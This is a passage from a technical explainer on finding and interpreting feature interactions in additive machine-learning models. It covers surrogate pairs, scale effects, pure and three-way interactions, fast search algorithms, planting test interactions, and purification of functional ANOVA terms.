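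Gao and Sun's results are less favourable, since weak surrogate pairs survived in the boosted trees they tested. They call correlated surrogates the hard case for every method. A low weight is a reason to suspect a pair, but weak real interactions also have low weights.

### Making trees reuse the same feature

When an analyst takes candidate interactions from a tree model, some false ones come from how the trees grow. A tree can represent a curved effect of living area by splitting on area twice. It can also split on area and then on number of rooms, which creates a rule with two features. If area and number of rooms are highly correlated, both trees may predict equally well.

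Friedman and Popescu discourage the second kind of tree with a splitting incentive. A tree normally splits on the feature that gives the largest improvement in fit. Their version first multiplies the improvement by a factor κ > 1 for any feature already used higher up on the same path. Suppose another split on area would improve the fit by 10 and a split on rooms by 11. With κ = 1.2, the value for area becomes 12, so the tree splits on area again.

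They recommend the largest κ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out data, since too high a value also keeps out real interactions. The incentive is well suited to filtering out curvature that looks like an interaction, but it does much less against surrogate pairs. If a path has split only on x₁, then x₂ and its copy x₃ are both new to that path, so κ doesn't help choose between them.

### Comparing with shuffled outcomes

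*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). It tests whether each feature takes part in any interaction, but doesn't identify the interacting pairs.

1. For each feature, measure how much its effect on the prediction differs from case to case. Without interactions, every case would show the same effect.
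2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, which leaves the correlations between features intact, and train the model again.
3. Measure the same variation in the new model, and repeat the shuffling, for example 100 times.
4. Flag a feature if its original variation exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

In one simulation, the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, where x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂ (correlation about 0.9). In 30 runs with 300 cases and 30 with 500, PINT almost always flagged x₁ and x₂ and never flagged x₃ or an irrelevant fourth feature.

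PINT fails when a false interaction is easier to learn than the true one. Herbinger and colleagues show this with an outcome based on x₁·exp(x₂) and a feature x₃ that almost equals exp(x₂). The model can then use the simple product x₁x₃ instead, so PINT flags x₃ too often. They prove that the false-positive rate can exceed the chosen 5% only to the extent that the model is more likely to learn a false interaction from the real outcomes than from shuffled ones.

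Curvature could cause that, because shuffling the outcomes also destroys the main effects. The retrained models then have no curve that could appear as a false interaction. Friedman and Popescu's baseline controls for this error better because it keeps the main effects and shuffles only the residuals.

### Removing redundant features first

A copy that is left out of the model cannot form a surrogate pair. In *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, Charran and Mahapatra (2023) tried this on three credit datasets, using another method, such as boosted trees, to choose a smaller set of features before training an EBM on them.

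On the first dataset, a feature called "recoveries" appeared in all five of the ordinary EBM's strongest interactions. After boosted trees had cut the 34 features to 13, it appeared in only one of the top five, and accuracy barely changed (99.95%, compared with 99.89%). Accuracy this high suggests that some features record events after the outcome, as money recovered from a defaulted loan would. If so, an analyst should remove them for that reason alone.

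The study is weak evidence that the discarded interactions were false. Charran and Mahapatra count an interaction as spurious if it ranks in the top 10% for importance but includes a feature from the bottom 10%. A pure interaction fits that description. By this count, the ordinary EBMs had only three spurious interactions across the three datasets. A selector can also keep the copy of a feature and discard the original, leaving only the surrogate pair available. It is safer to remove a feature because of what it measures, for instance when two columns record the same quantity.

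### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people with neither of two risk factors, 20% of those with either one alone, and 40% of those with both. Whether the factors interact depends on the scale used to measure risk.

| Scale | Risk with both factors if effects simply add | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 30% | +10 percentage points |
| Log odds | 36% | +0.17 |
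| Log risk | 40% | None |

All three rows describe the same data correctly. Even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. If the risk with both factors were 35%, the interaction would be +5 percentage points in risk but about −0.04 in log odds.

A measure with a limited range can also create a false interaction. Suppose two teaching methods each add 20 points to a pupil's score of 60, but the test stops at 90. Pupils who get both methods score 90 instead of 100, which produces an interaction of −10 that may reflect only the test's limit, not how pupils learn. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) warn in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* that wrong assumptions about the outcome's distribution or measurement can bias interaction estimates and produce many false positives. Neither flexible main effects nor independent features solve this problem.

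Modelling the outcome on the wrong scale often produces false interactions in a recognisable pattern. If the outcome is a nonlinear function of an additive score, most pairs of features with strong main effects will interact, and the strongest main effects will tend to produce the largest interactions. An analyst who sees this pattern can refit the model with another plausible link function. If many interactions shrink together, the original scale probably caused them.

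An explanation should state the scale on which the model adds its terms, because the model's graphs are exact only on that scale. For a decision about risk, it should also give the predicted risks. In the example, removing one factor prevents 200 cases per 1,000 people who have both factors, but only 100 per 1,000 people who have only that factor. A health service with limited money should treat people with both factors first, even if its model predicts log risk and contains no interaction.

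### Predictions where there are no data

With correlated features, partial dependence requires predictions for cases unlike any in the data. Take two standard normal features with correlation 0.9. Among cases with x₁ = 2, x₂ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. But partial dependence also sets x₁ to 2 for the half of the cases in which x₂ is negative, and those values are more than four of these standard deviations below that mean.

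If x₁ and x₂ are almost identical in the data, x₁² and x₁x₂ fit about equally well. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, x₁² is 4 and x₁x₂ is −4. An interaction score that includes this point depends on an extrapolation that we can't check against any observation.

Herbinger and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulation where the slope of x₁ was +3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. Their method had to identify x₃ as the feature to split the cases on. Using partial dependence, it always did so when the correlation between x₁ and x₃ was 0.7 or lower. At 0.9, it chose the wrong feature in 30% of runs with a neural network, but in only one of 30 runs with a correctly specified additive model.

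Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this extrapolation. They change a feature's value only within a narrow interval, and only for cases already in that interval, then add up the resulting changes in the prediction. In Herbinger and colleagues' simulation, ALE identified the right feature every time. SAILS uses the same kind of local change, and Heiß and colleagues found that it correctly detected no interaction for a noise feature that was strongly correlated with the feature under study.

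FAST scores the residuals of real cases, so it makes no artificial predictions, but its scores can still be misleading when some regions contain few cases. In pure noise, a quadrant with three cases adds as much to the score on average as one with 300, so a high score may come from only a few cases.

### A short diagnostic sequence

These checks apply to feature pairs that have already passed a test against chance. The order matters because changing the scale or the main effects changes every pair's score.

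1. **Check the scale.** Refit the model with another plausible link function. If the interaction disappears, report it only together with its scale.
2. **Free the main effects.** Let the single-feature curves bend until held-out predictions stop improving, then score the pair again. If the score collapses, the data can't distinguish the interaction from curvature, and the simpler model is the better choice.
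3. **Count the cases.** Plot the number of cases across the pair's surface, and score the pair again without the nearly empty regions.
4. **Try the rivals.** Find every feature closely related to either member of the pair, including by a curve, and put the rival pairs into the same model. Then remove each pair in turn and compare predictions on new cases.

The last check needs a lot of data. If the true interaction explains 2% of the outcome's variance and a rival feature has a correlation of 0.95 with one of the true pair's features, swapping in the rival lowers the explained variance by only about 0.2 percentage points. When there is too little data to detect a difference that small, the analyst should report both pairs as alternatives, or choose between them using outside knowledge and state the reason.

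## Finding the interactions that screening misses

The checks in the previous section apply only to pairs that already have high scores. A real interaction can also get a low score, and the remedy depends on the reason. A better score will find a pattern that is too fine for a crude one, but no pair score will help when three features act jointly and no pair of them shows an interaction.

### Pairs with no single-feature signal

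Single-feature filters, staged searches under the hierarchy rule, and greedy decision trees all test features one at a time before testing pairs, so they can miss a pure interaction.

Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, prove this for trees. Let m be the expected outcome, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ interact, that no other term of m contains exactly one of them, and that both are independent of the remaining features. Take any region that restricts x₁ to a set I and the remaining features to sets I₃, I₄ and so on, but leaves x₂ free. Then

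$$E[m \mid x_1 \in I,\ x_3 \in I_3, \dots] = E[m \mid x_3 \in I_3, \dots]$$

The interaction averages zero over x₂ at every value of x₁, so if a tree splits on x₁, both halves have the same expected outcome and the split gains nothing except by chance. The same is true of a split on x₂. Any feature with an effect of its own will look like a better choice, so the tree will probably split on neither x₁ nor x₂.

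Their simulations show how much this costs. In one, six features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 10(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ plus noise. With 500 cases, the errors in estimating the noise-free outcome were:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Predicting the average for everyone | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.51 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.42 |
| Random split random forest | 0.19 |
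| Interaction forest | 0.15 |

The interaction accounts for 0.69 of the total variance of 1.03, so the random forest missed a large part of the interaction. More data helped little. Even with a million cases, the random forest's error was larger than that of either of the last two methods with 5,000.

Those two methods change how a tree splits. An interaction forest draws pairs of features and also considers splits that use both at once, such as separating one quadrant from the other three, or two opposite quadrants from the other two. A random split random forest first splits on a random feature at a random point, then makes the best ordinary split on each side. It tries several of these combinations and keeps the best. A split on x₂ becomes useful once the tree has randomly split on x₁.

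When the interacting features also had main effects, the ordinary forest did about as well as the modified ones. It did worse when main effects were weak, especially when there were many irrelevant features. On a function made up of two interactions with very weak main effects, increasing the number of features from 4 to 30 raised the ordinary forest's error from 0.31 to 1.34, while the interaction forest's error rose only from 0.17 to 0.33.

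Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, work out which interactions greedy trees can find when features are independent and equal −1 or 1 with equal probability. The condition is that the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ meets this condition, although x₂x₃ breaks even the weak hierarchy rule. A tree can split on x₁, which gives x₂ an effect within each half, and then on x₂, which does the same for x₃. The function x₁x₂ alone fails the condition because its only term adds two new features at once.

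If a function meets the condition and its coefficients don't cancel, the number of cases a greedy tree needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Otherwise it grows exponentially, even without noise. A tree that optimised all its splits together would need a number of cases that grows only logarithmically in both situations, but finding that tree takes too much computation. A lower-order term helps the greedy tree little if its coefficient is very small. For the function αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with small α, the required number of cases grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to the exponential limit.

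Pure interactions may be rarer than a simulation's name suggests. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) re-examines an earlier study which concluded that random forests are poor at learning genetic interactions. One of that study's models was called "interaction only" because the outcome depended on the product of two features coded 0 and 1, but such a product also contains main effects, as in the house-price example. After purification, the interactions in the different models were equally strong, but the main effects in one model were three times as strong as in another. The forests were better at recovering interactions whose features had stronger main effects.

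Recoding the features doesn't make a pure interaction easier to find. Thanei, Meinshausen and Shah (2016), in *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data*, start with y = x₁x₂ for features equal to −1 or 1. Adding 1 to each feature turns this into y = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂ in terms of the new features, which formally satisfies the strong hierarchy rule. But the average outcome is still the same for both values of x₁, so a search that starts with main effects will still fail.

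### Does scoring on residuals neglect pure pairs?

Main effects cannot explain any of a pure interaction, so all of it stays in the residual, like the exclusive-or pattern that FAST's four quadrants explained completely. Krishnamoorthy gets this backwards when he argues that FAST has a similar weakness. He writes that two features with negligible effects of their own "contribute little residual to explain" and may get a low priority.

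Later in the paper, he makes the weaker claim that a pure pair has to compete with every other pair for a limited number of places. This is true of all pairs. If the main effects are fitted well, a pair gets no advantage from having features with strong main effects.

His own method, IAIML, scores a pair by how much more the two features reveal about the outcome together than separately:

$$I(x_j, x_k;\, y) - I(x_j;\, y) - I(x_k;\, y)$$

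Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about y from knowing the features. If y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair yes-or-no features, each feature alone gives 0 bits and the pair gives 1 bit, so the score is 1. If both features are copies of a fair yes-or-no outcome, each gives 1 bit and the pair also gives 1 bit, so the score is −1. IAIML computes the score from a coarse grid with four intervals per feature.

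The score does detect pure pairs, but strong main effects can also raise it when the features don't interact on the model's scale. Suppose two independent risk factors, each present in half of the cases, give log odds of −4 when neither is present, 0 when one is and +4 when both are. The log odds are exactly additive, yet the score is about 0.09 bits. Correlation between the features can lower the score, because information they share counts against the pair.

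Krishnamoorthy compared six models on 40 datasets, 24 of them real and 16 synthetic. The table shows the AUC on some of the synthetic datasets, each with about 10,000 cases. The IAIML column is for the version that adds explicit pair terms.

| Dataset | IAIML | EBM | XGBoost | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs among 100 features | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Three products without main effects | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
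| True pair with correlated proxies | 0.907 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.949 |

IAIML did best where single features carried little signal, as intended. But the first row is also good evidence for FAST. The EBM could include only five of 4,950 possible pairs, yet it came within 0.004 of IAIML, while both tree-based methods fell far behind. It could hardly have done so without finding the hidden pairs. The EBM was also slightly ahead of IAIML on the exclusive-or data, which should show most clearly whether a method overlooks pure pairs.

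Over all 40 datasets, the EBM had a mean AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.905 for this version of IAIML. This advantage is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the EBM scored higher on 29 datasets and lower on 9. IAIML's models were much more compact, with about 120 components on average, while the EBMs had over 3,000 table cells.

Krishnamoorthy's evidence against single-feature filters is more convincing. When he replaced the pair score with a score based on each feature alone, the mean AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.853.

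A method can also find the right features but fail to model their interaction. This happened on one dataset whose outcome followed a rule from modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around like the hours on a clock. The version of IAIML with explicit pair terms had an AUC of 0.710, because none of its four formulas fits such a rule. A second version, which uses the scores to choose which features enter a search for yes-or-no patterns, reached 0.997.

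### Three features that act only together

Suppose y = x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability. If we fix x₁ and x₂, then x₃ is still equally likely to make the outcome −1 or 1, so

$$E[y \mid x_1, x_2] = x_1x_2\,E[x_3] = 0$$

The same is true of the other two pairs, so even free pair surfaces miss this product. FAST and the information score both give every pair a score of zero, apart from noise, although the three features together determine the outcome exactly.

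One of Krishnamoorthy's synthetic datasets contains a parity rule over two groups of three features. With 10,000 cases and only 12 features, all six models had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, which is practically guessing. Two of the six were the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM, which can in principle represent this kind of interaction. An analyst who took candidate terms from one of these models would therefore get nothing useful.

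The direct way to find a three-way parity is to score triples. Eight cells, one for each combination of values, explain all of the variance in y = x₁x₂x₃. With 12 features there are only 220 triples. With 100 features, scoring every triple is still feasible if the score is quick to compute, but the cutoff has to account for many more chances of a false positive.

A three-way interaction is easier for a tree to find when some of its features also have effects of their own. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a tree can split on x₁ and x₂ for their main effects, after which x₃ has an effect in each resulting region. Pair scores would still miss the interaction. A tree model that predicts clearly better than an additive model with all pairs therefore suggests a higher-order interaction. Equal performance doesn't rule out a pure interaction, one with no lower-order effects, because the tree model may have missed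 it too.

### Patterns too fine for four quadrants

Now take a pair with the outcome

$$y = \sin(\pi x_1)\,\sin(\pi x_2)$$

and let both features be independent and standard normal. This is a pure interaction with no noise, but the sign of y changes whenever either feature passes a whole number. A quadrant contains many regions of opposite sign, and they mostly cancel.

The average of sin(πx) is about 0.295 over positive x and −0.295 over negative x. Because the features are independent, each quadrant's mean is the product of two such averages, or ±0.087. The quadrant means therefore explain about 0.0075 (0.087²) of the total variance of 0.25, or 3%. Moving the cuts away from zero lowers this share. The product x₁x₂ explains about a millionth of the variance.

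A pair like this can still rank first if the dataset is large and no other pair scores higher. But an ordinary interaction that explains a tenth as much of the outcome could easily outrank it, as could a false pair that is a proxy for a strong one.

The analyst can use a finer score, such as the drop in error from fitting a small flexible surface to a pair of features. This takes more computation and makes high scores from noise more likely, so it works best with many cases. To reduce the computation, the analyst can apply the finer score only to features that an expert expects to have cyclical or threshold effects, such as the hour of the day.

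### What main effects absorb

Correlation can weaken an interaction before the scoring of pairs begins. The previous section gave an example in which two curves absorbed 64% of the variance of a product. To derive that figure, let y = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The product resembles a sum of two curves because x₁ and x₂ tend to be large together, so consider the sum a(x₁² − 1) + a(x₂² − 1). For normal features,

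$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1x_2,\, x_1^2) = 2\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_1^2) = 2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_1^2,\, x_2^2) = 2\rho^2$$

Least squares chooses a so that what remains of y is uncorrelated with x₁², which requires

$$2\rho = 2a + 2\rho^2 a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}$$

With ρ = 0.5, a is 0.4. The two parabolas explain a variance of 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The variance of y is 1 + ρ² = 1.25, so the main effects explain 0.8/1.25 = 64% of it. No other pair of curves could explain more, because the residual already averages zero at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂.

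The general formula for the absorbed share is 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)². It rises steeply with the correlation, to 99% at ρ = 0.9.

The crude score falls even more than these figures suggest. If the features were independent, quadrants with cuts at zero would explain 41% of the variance of x₁x₂. At a correlation of 0.5, they explain only 10% after the main effects are fitted. The interaction is just as strong in the formula, but it can now rank below pairs it would otherwise have easily outranked.

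### A second round of screening

Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) studied several of these problems together in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, comparing the EBM with their own method, GAMI-Lin-T, on four simulated functions. Each dataset had 30 features, of which ten affected the outcome, ten were correlated with those but had no effect, and ten were irrelevant and independent of the rest. The datasets had 50,000 or 500,000 cases, half of them for training, and the correlation was either 0 or 0.5.

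The first function contained all 45 pairwise products of the ten active features. The second contained eight pairs of various shapes, the third contained four pairs, two of which involved sine waves, and the fourth contained several products with two three-way terms. Both models could include 45 pairs for the first function and ten for the others. The table shows mean squared errors for the first three functions with 500,000 cases and a correlation of 0.5. A perfect model would have an error of 0.25, which is the variance of the noise.

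| Function | True pairs FAST missed | EBM | GAMI-Lin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 products | None | 0.690 | 0.270 |
| Eight pairs of various shapes | 2 | 0.355 | 0.260 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 2 | 0.461 | 0.271 |

In the second function, FAST missed the pairs x₁, x₂ and x₇, x₈ with both 50,000 and 500,000 cases. The effect of the first pair is 0.25x₁x₂, and the effect of the second depends on the sum of its variables but stays between −1 and 0. More data couldn't help because surrogates of the six stronger pairs had taken the remaining places. In the third function, FAST missed both sine pairs.

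The first row shows why a selection should not be judged by the model's accuracy. FAST found every pair, but the EBM still had by far its worst result on the three functions. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to fitting the main effects once and then freezing them. The main effects absorb part of the interactions, and later stages cannot correct this. With uncorrelated features and 500,000 cases, the two models were almost equally accurate on all three functions.

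GAMI-Lin-T found the sine pairs by replacing the four quadrants with a small tree for each pair of features. The tree splits on one feature, up to two levels deep, and fits a piecewise linear function with five knots to the other feature in each part. GAMI-Lin-T then swaps the features' roles and keeps the better fit.

A second round recovered the two missing pairs in the second function. After fitting its first ten pairs, GAMI-Lin-T refits the main effects and scores every pair again on the new residuals. The model had by then accounted for the six strong interactions, so little variation was left for their surrogates to explain, and the two missing pairs ranked highest. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version of the method in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*. It selects ten pairs per round by default and runs up to five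 rounds. They argue that a short list is safe because a later round can pick up what an earlier one missed. That holds for pairs that ranked below surrogates, but not for patterns the score can't detect.

These results no longer apply to InterpretML's default settings. For regression, the current default would include 150 of the 435 possible pairs, so a true pair just outside the top ten would enter the model, along with many false ones. The analyst can also use InterpretML's ranking function for a second round.

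Hu and colleagues then applied the models to a million observations of home mortgages, with over 50 features, to predict which loans would have trouble such as bankruptcy or a payment delay of 180 days or more. Two of the four strongest pairs in GAMI-Lin-T were missing from the ten pairs in the EBM. Both included the borrower's credit score, one with the unemployment rate and the other with an indicator for the period before the financial crisis. Several of the EBM's pairs instead involved late delinquency, a status that applied to only 0.2% of the observations.

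Nobody knows the true interactions in these data, though the researchers found the missing pairs plausible and had seen them in other studies. Leaving them out had only a slight effect on accuracy, with an AUC of 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T and 0.853 for the EBM. A neural-network model that also used FAST missed the unemployment pair, but it found the pair and predicted better when the researchers lengthened the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist is the easiest remedy, provided that a later step removes the weak pairs.

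### Searching without scoring every pair

With 100,000 features or more, scoring every pair takes a lot of computation, even if each score is quick to compute. Restricting the search to features with main effects would solve this but miss pure interactions. Two algorithms avoid both problems by searching directly for the interaction pattern.

*Random Intersection Trees* (Shah and Meinshausen, 2013) addresses yes-or-no features and an outcome with two classes. The algorithm picks a random case from the class of interest and lists the features present in it. It then picks another case from the same class and keeps only the features present in both. After a few more cases, most features have dropped out, and combinations common in the class tend to remain. The algorithm repeats this many times and discards combinations also common in the other class. It arranges the comparisons in a tree so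 that many later ones can share the same early ones.

Suppose each of 1,000 features is present in 10% of cases in both classes. In the class of interest, the first two features always occur together, while everything else is independent. Neither feature alone helps predict the class. The chance that three random cases from this class all contain both features is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. For any other pair, it is 0.01³, or one in a million. If we draw three cases 10,000 times, the true pair should turn up about ten times, and hardly any other pair should turn up more than once.

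The same method can find larger combinations without their size being set in advance. Shah and Meinshausen tested it on the final positions of tic-tac-toe, where the winning patterns are lines of three and a single square is a weak predictor of who won. After they added 100 irrelevant features, there were more than 100 million possible combinations of three to five features, and the 40 patterns that the algorithm selected most often included all 16 winning ones. A simple classifier built from its patterns made no errors even with 400 irrelevant features, whereas random forests began to make errors beyond about 100.

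The search is fastest when most features are absent in most cases, as with words in documents. Continuous features first need thresholds, and if a feature's absence matters, that absence needs its own feature.

The xyz algorithm of Thanei and colleagues looks for products instead. Suppose that all features and the outcome equal −1 or 1, and that y = x_jx_k in every case. Multiplying both sides by x_k gives

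$$y\,x_k = x_j$$

because x_k² is 1. The search for an interacting pair thus becomes a search for two matching columns, one from the table of features and one from the same table after multiplying every feature by y. A computer can find matching columns by sorting, without comparing each column with every other.

Real interactions don't match in every case, so the algorithm works with small random samples:

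1. Pick M cases at random.
2. Sort the columns by their values in those cases, and find all exact matches.
3. Check the matching pairs on the full data, and keep the strong ones.
4. Repeat with new cases.

If a pair matches in a share γ of all cases, it matches in all M sampled cases with probability γ^M. With M = 21, this probability is 3.3% for a strong pair with γ = 0.85, but about one in two million for an unrelated pair with γ = 0.5. After 100 repetitions, the chance that the algorithm has missed the strong pair is only about 3%, but it would almost certainly miss a weak pair with γ = 0.6.

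Thanei and colleagues ran these 100 repetitions on genetic data from 859 heart patients, with 687,253 features and more than 10¹¹ possible pairs. The search took 280 seconds on one processor core. For continuous features, one version of the algorithm keeps only the sign of each value. This makes it fast, but it would have the same difficulty as quadrants with cuts at zero in detecting interactions like the sine pair.

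A high match rate in these data doesn't by itself indicate an interaction. About 79% of the patients had coronary disease, so two features that are nearly always equal would match the outcome in about 79% of cases even if they had no relation to the disease. The analyst should therefore search the residuals of a main-effects model. Thanei and colleagues do this when they build xyz into a lasso. In their simulations with 1,000 cases and up to 1,000 features, this lasso was about as accurate as one that included every pairwise product. When the interacting features had no main effects, a two-stage lasso that considered only products of selected main effects did much worse.

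### Planting a known interaction

On the original heart data, xyz and two competing searches all found pairs of similar strength, so the comparison did not show which was best at finding a strong interaction. The data may not have contained one. Thanei and colleagues therefore added artificial interactions to the data, and xyz found these much faster than the other searches did.

Any analyst can use the same idea to test a selection procedure on their own data:

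1. Keep the real features, with all their correlations and gaps.
2. Choose a pair that the finished model does not contain, and add a joint effect of that pair to the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, add it to the predicted log odds and draw new outcomes at random.
3. Rerun the whole procedure, including the main effects and the cutoff.
4. Record the planted pair's rank after screening and whether it reaches the final model, then repeat with other pairs.

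The planted effect should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. Its shape matters as much as its size. Almost any procedure will detect a plain product of two independent features. An exclusive-or tests whether the procedure depends on main effects, a sine wave tests the resolution of the score, and a product of two correlated features tests how much of the interaction the main effects absorb. A three-way parity tests whether the procedure can find interactions beyond pairs.

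The planted pair's rank helps show where screening failed. If the pair ranks 300th, the problem is the score, and the analyst needs a finer one or a second round. If it ranks fifth but does not reach the final model, the cutoff is too strict for effects of that size.

One successful run proves little, so the analyst should plant the effect in at least 20 different pairs, one at a time. Even if the procedure finds all 20, its true success rate for such pairs could be as low as about 86% (at 95% confidence). If it finds only eight, a pair's absence from the finished model is weak evidence that the pair has no interaction of that size and shape.

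## Reading the finished model

The graphs of a finished additive model always describe the model, but they can be a poor guide to the outcome if the model is missing a term.

Take two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome that is 1 only if both features are 1, like a lamp wired through two switches. Suppose the features are independent and each equals 1 in half of the cases. The outcome then splits into a constant of 0.25 and three other parts:

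| x₁ | x₂ | Outcome | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction | Prediction without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The outcome has a variance of 0.1875, and each of the three parts contributes 0.0625, so a model without the pair term explains two thirds of the variance. When both switches are off, that model predicts −0.25, but the true value is 0. Its two graphs each step up from −0.25 to +0.25, and they describe its predictions exactly, including this wrong one.

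A reader of these graphs would think that either switch alone gets the lamp halfway to being lit. Because the features are independent, adding the pair term doesn't change the two curves, but it does add a heat map that shows where they are misleading.

When features are related, leaving a pair out of the model can also distort the graph of a feature outside that pair. Suppose a third feature, x₃, has no effect on the lamp, but equals 1 in 90% of the cases where the switches agree and in 10% of the cases where they differ. It is unrelated to either switch alone. A model with three main effects and no pair gives x₃ a curve that steps from −0.20 to +0.20, almost as large a step as the switches' own curves have. Once the model includes the pair, the curve for x₃ is flat.

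### One set of predictions, many sets of graphs

Even a model with the right terms has no unique set of graphs, because a single-feature effect can sit in the main effect or in the pair surface. Here are three versions of the lamp:

| Version | Constant | Each switch | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +1 if both are on |
| B | 0 | +1 if on | −1 if at least one is on |
| C | 0.25 | +0.25 if on, −0.25 if off | +0.25 if they agree, −0.25 if they differ |

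All three versions predict 1 when both switches are on and 0 otherwise. But version A suggests neither switch matters alone, while version B suggests that each has a strong effect alone and that the two interfere with each other.

The pair term implies that the effect of x₁ is 1 larger when x₂ is on than when it is off. This difference is the same in every version of the heat map, so a reader can safely compute it from any of them, but the colour of a single cell means little without a rule for dividing up the effects.

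### Purification

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* supplies such a rule. A pair term may keep only what no function of one of its features can express. For a pair surface stored as a table, the algorithm is short:

1. Average each row, weighting every cell by its share of the cases. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the main effect of the row's feature.
2. Do the same for each column.
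3. Repeat both steps until all the rows and columns average zero.
4. Subtract each main effect's own average and add it to the constant.

If the model has triples, the algorithm starts there and moves the surplus to the pairs. Whatever it subtracts from one term it adds to others, so the predictions cannot change.

If the switches are independent and each is on half the time, version A can be converted to version C by moving averages out of the table. The row for x₁ on contains 1 and 0, so its average of 0.5 moves to the curve for x₁, leaving +0.5 and −0.5. The row for x₁ off contains only zeros, so nothing moves. The column for x₂ on now contains +0.5 and 0, so its average of 0.25 moves to the curve for x₂. The column for x₂ off contains −0.5 and 0, so −0.25 moves to the same curve. Every row and column now averages zero. The curve for x₁ is 0.5 when x₁ is on and 0 when it is off, so centring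 it moves 0.25 into the constant.

Now suppose that x₂ is on in 80% of the cases, still independently of x₁. The same steps with the new weights give different graphs:

| Term | x₂ on in 50% of cases | x₂ on in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| x₁ on / off | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.40 / −0.40 |
| x₂ on / off | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.10 / −0.40 |
| Pair: both on | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Pair: only x₁ on | −0.25 | −0.40 |
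| Pair: only x₂ on | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Pair: both off | +0.25 | +0.40 |

Adding up either column for any setting of the switches still gives 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm finishes in one pass when the features are independent, but takes longer when they are correlated. Suppose each switch is on half the time and the two agree in 80% of cases. After the first pass, the curve for x₁ rises by 0.80 and the curve for x₂ by 0.32. The rises differ only because the algorithm started with the rows, and further passes bring both to 0.50. The purification paper proves that the amount still to be moved at least halves with each pass.

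The pure interaction in each cell of a two-by-two table can also be calculated directly, as plus or minus a constant divided by the cell's share of the cases. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) generalises this formula to features with more categories and calls its building block a signed inverse likelihood. For the correlated switches, the constant is 0.04, so the pair term is +0.10 in the two common cells and −0.40 in the two rare ones. The strongest colours in a purified heat map can therefore mark the combinations with the fewest cases, which is another reason to plot the case counts.

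For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs the decomposition explicitly and shows that it is unique if the probability density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of values within the features' ranges. Real data often violate this condition. If the two switches always agree, for example, it is impossible to distinguish a main effect of x₁ from a main effect of x₂ or an effect of the pair, however much data is available.

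### What one curve means

The curve for x₁ rises by 0.50 in one column of the table and by 0.80 in the other, although the model is the same. The rise equals the share of cases in which x₂ is on. Turning on x₁ adds 1 when x₂ is on and 0 when it is off, so no single case has an effect of 0.50 or 0.80.

A main effect alone shows a feature's average effect in one population. Two hospitals that purify the same model on their own patients can get different curves for age, even though their predictions for any given patient are identical. Anyone reading a feature's curve should therefore know which selected pairs contain that feature. For a feature that belongs to a pair, the clearest display is often a separate curve for each value of its partner, with the pair's contribution added in.

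The analyst also has to choose the weights. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* compares uniform weights, the training data's frequencies, and a mixture of the two. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the training data's distribution. This distribution is the natural choice for describing the people a model serves, though its frequencies are unreliable in nearly empty cells. Uniform weights give combinations that never occur the same importance as common ones.

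In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this pattern, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. An EBM needs less correction because it fits the main effects first. Even so, in a model of deaths in intensive care, purification visibly changed the EBM's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because the pair terms had been hiding noise.

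### How much the graphs leave out

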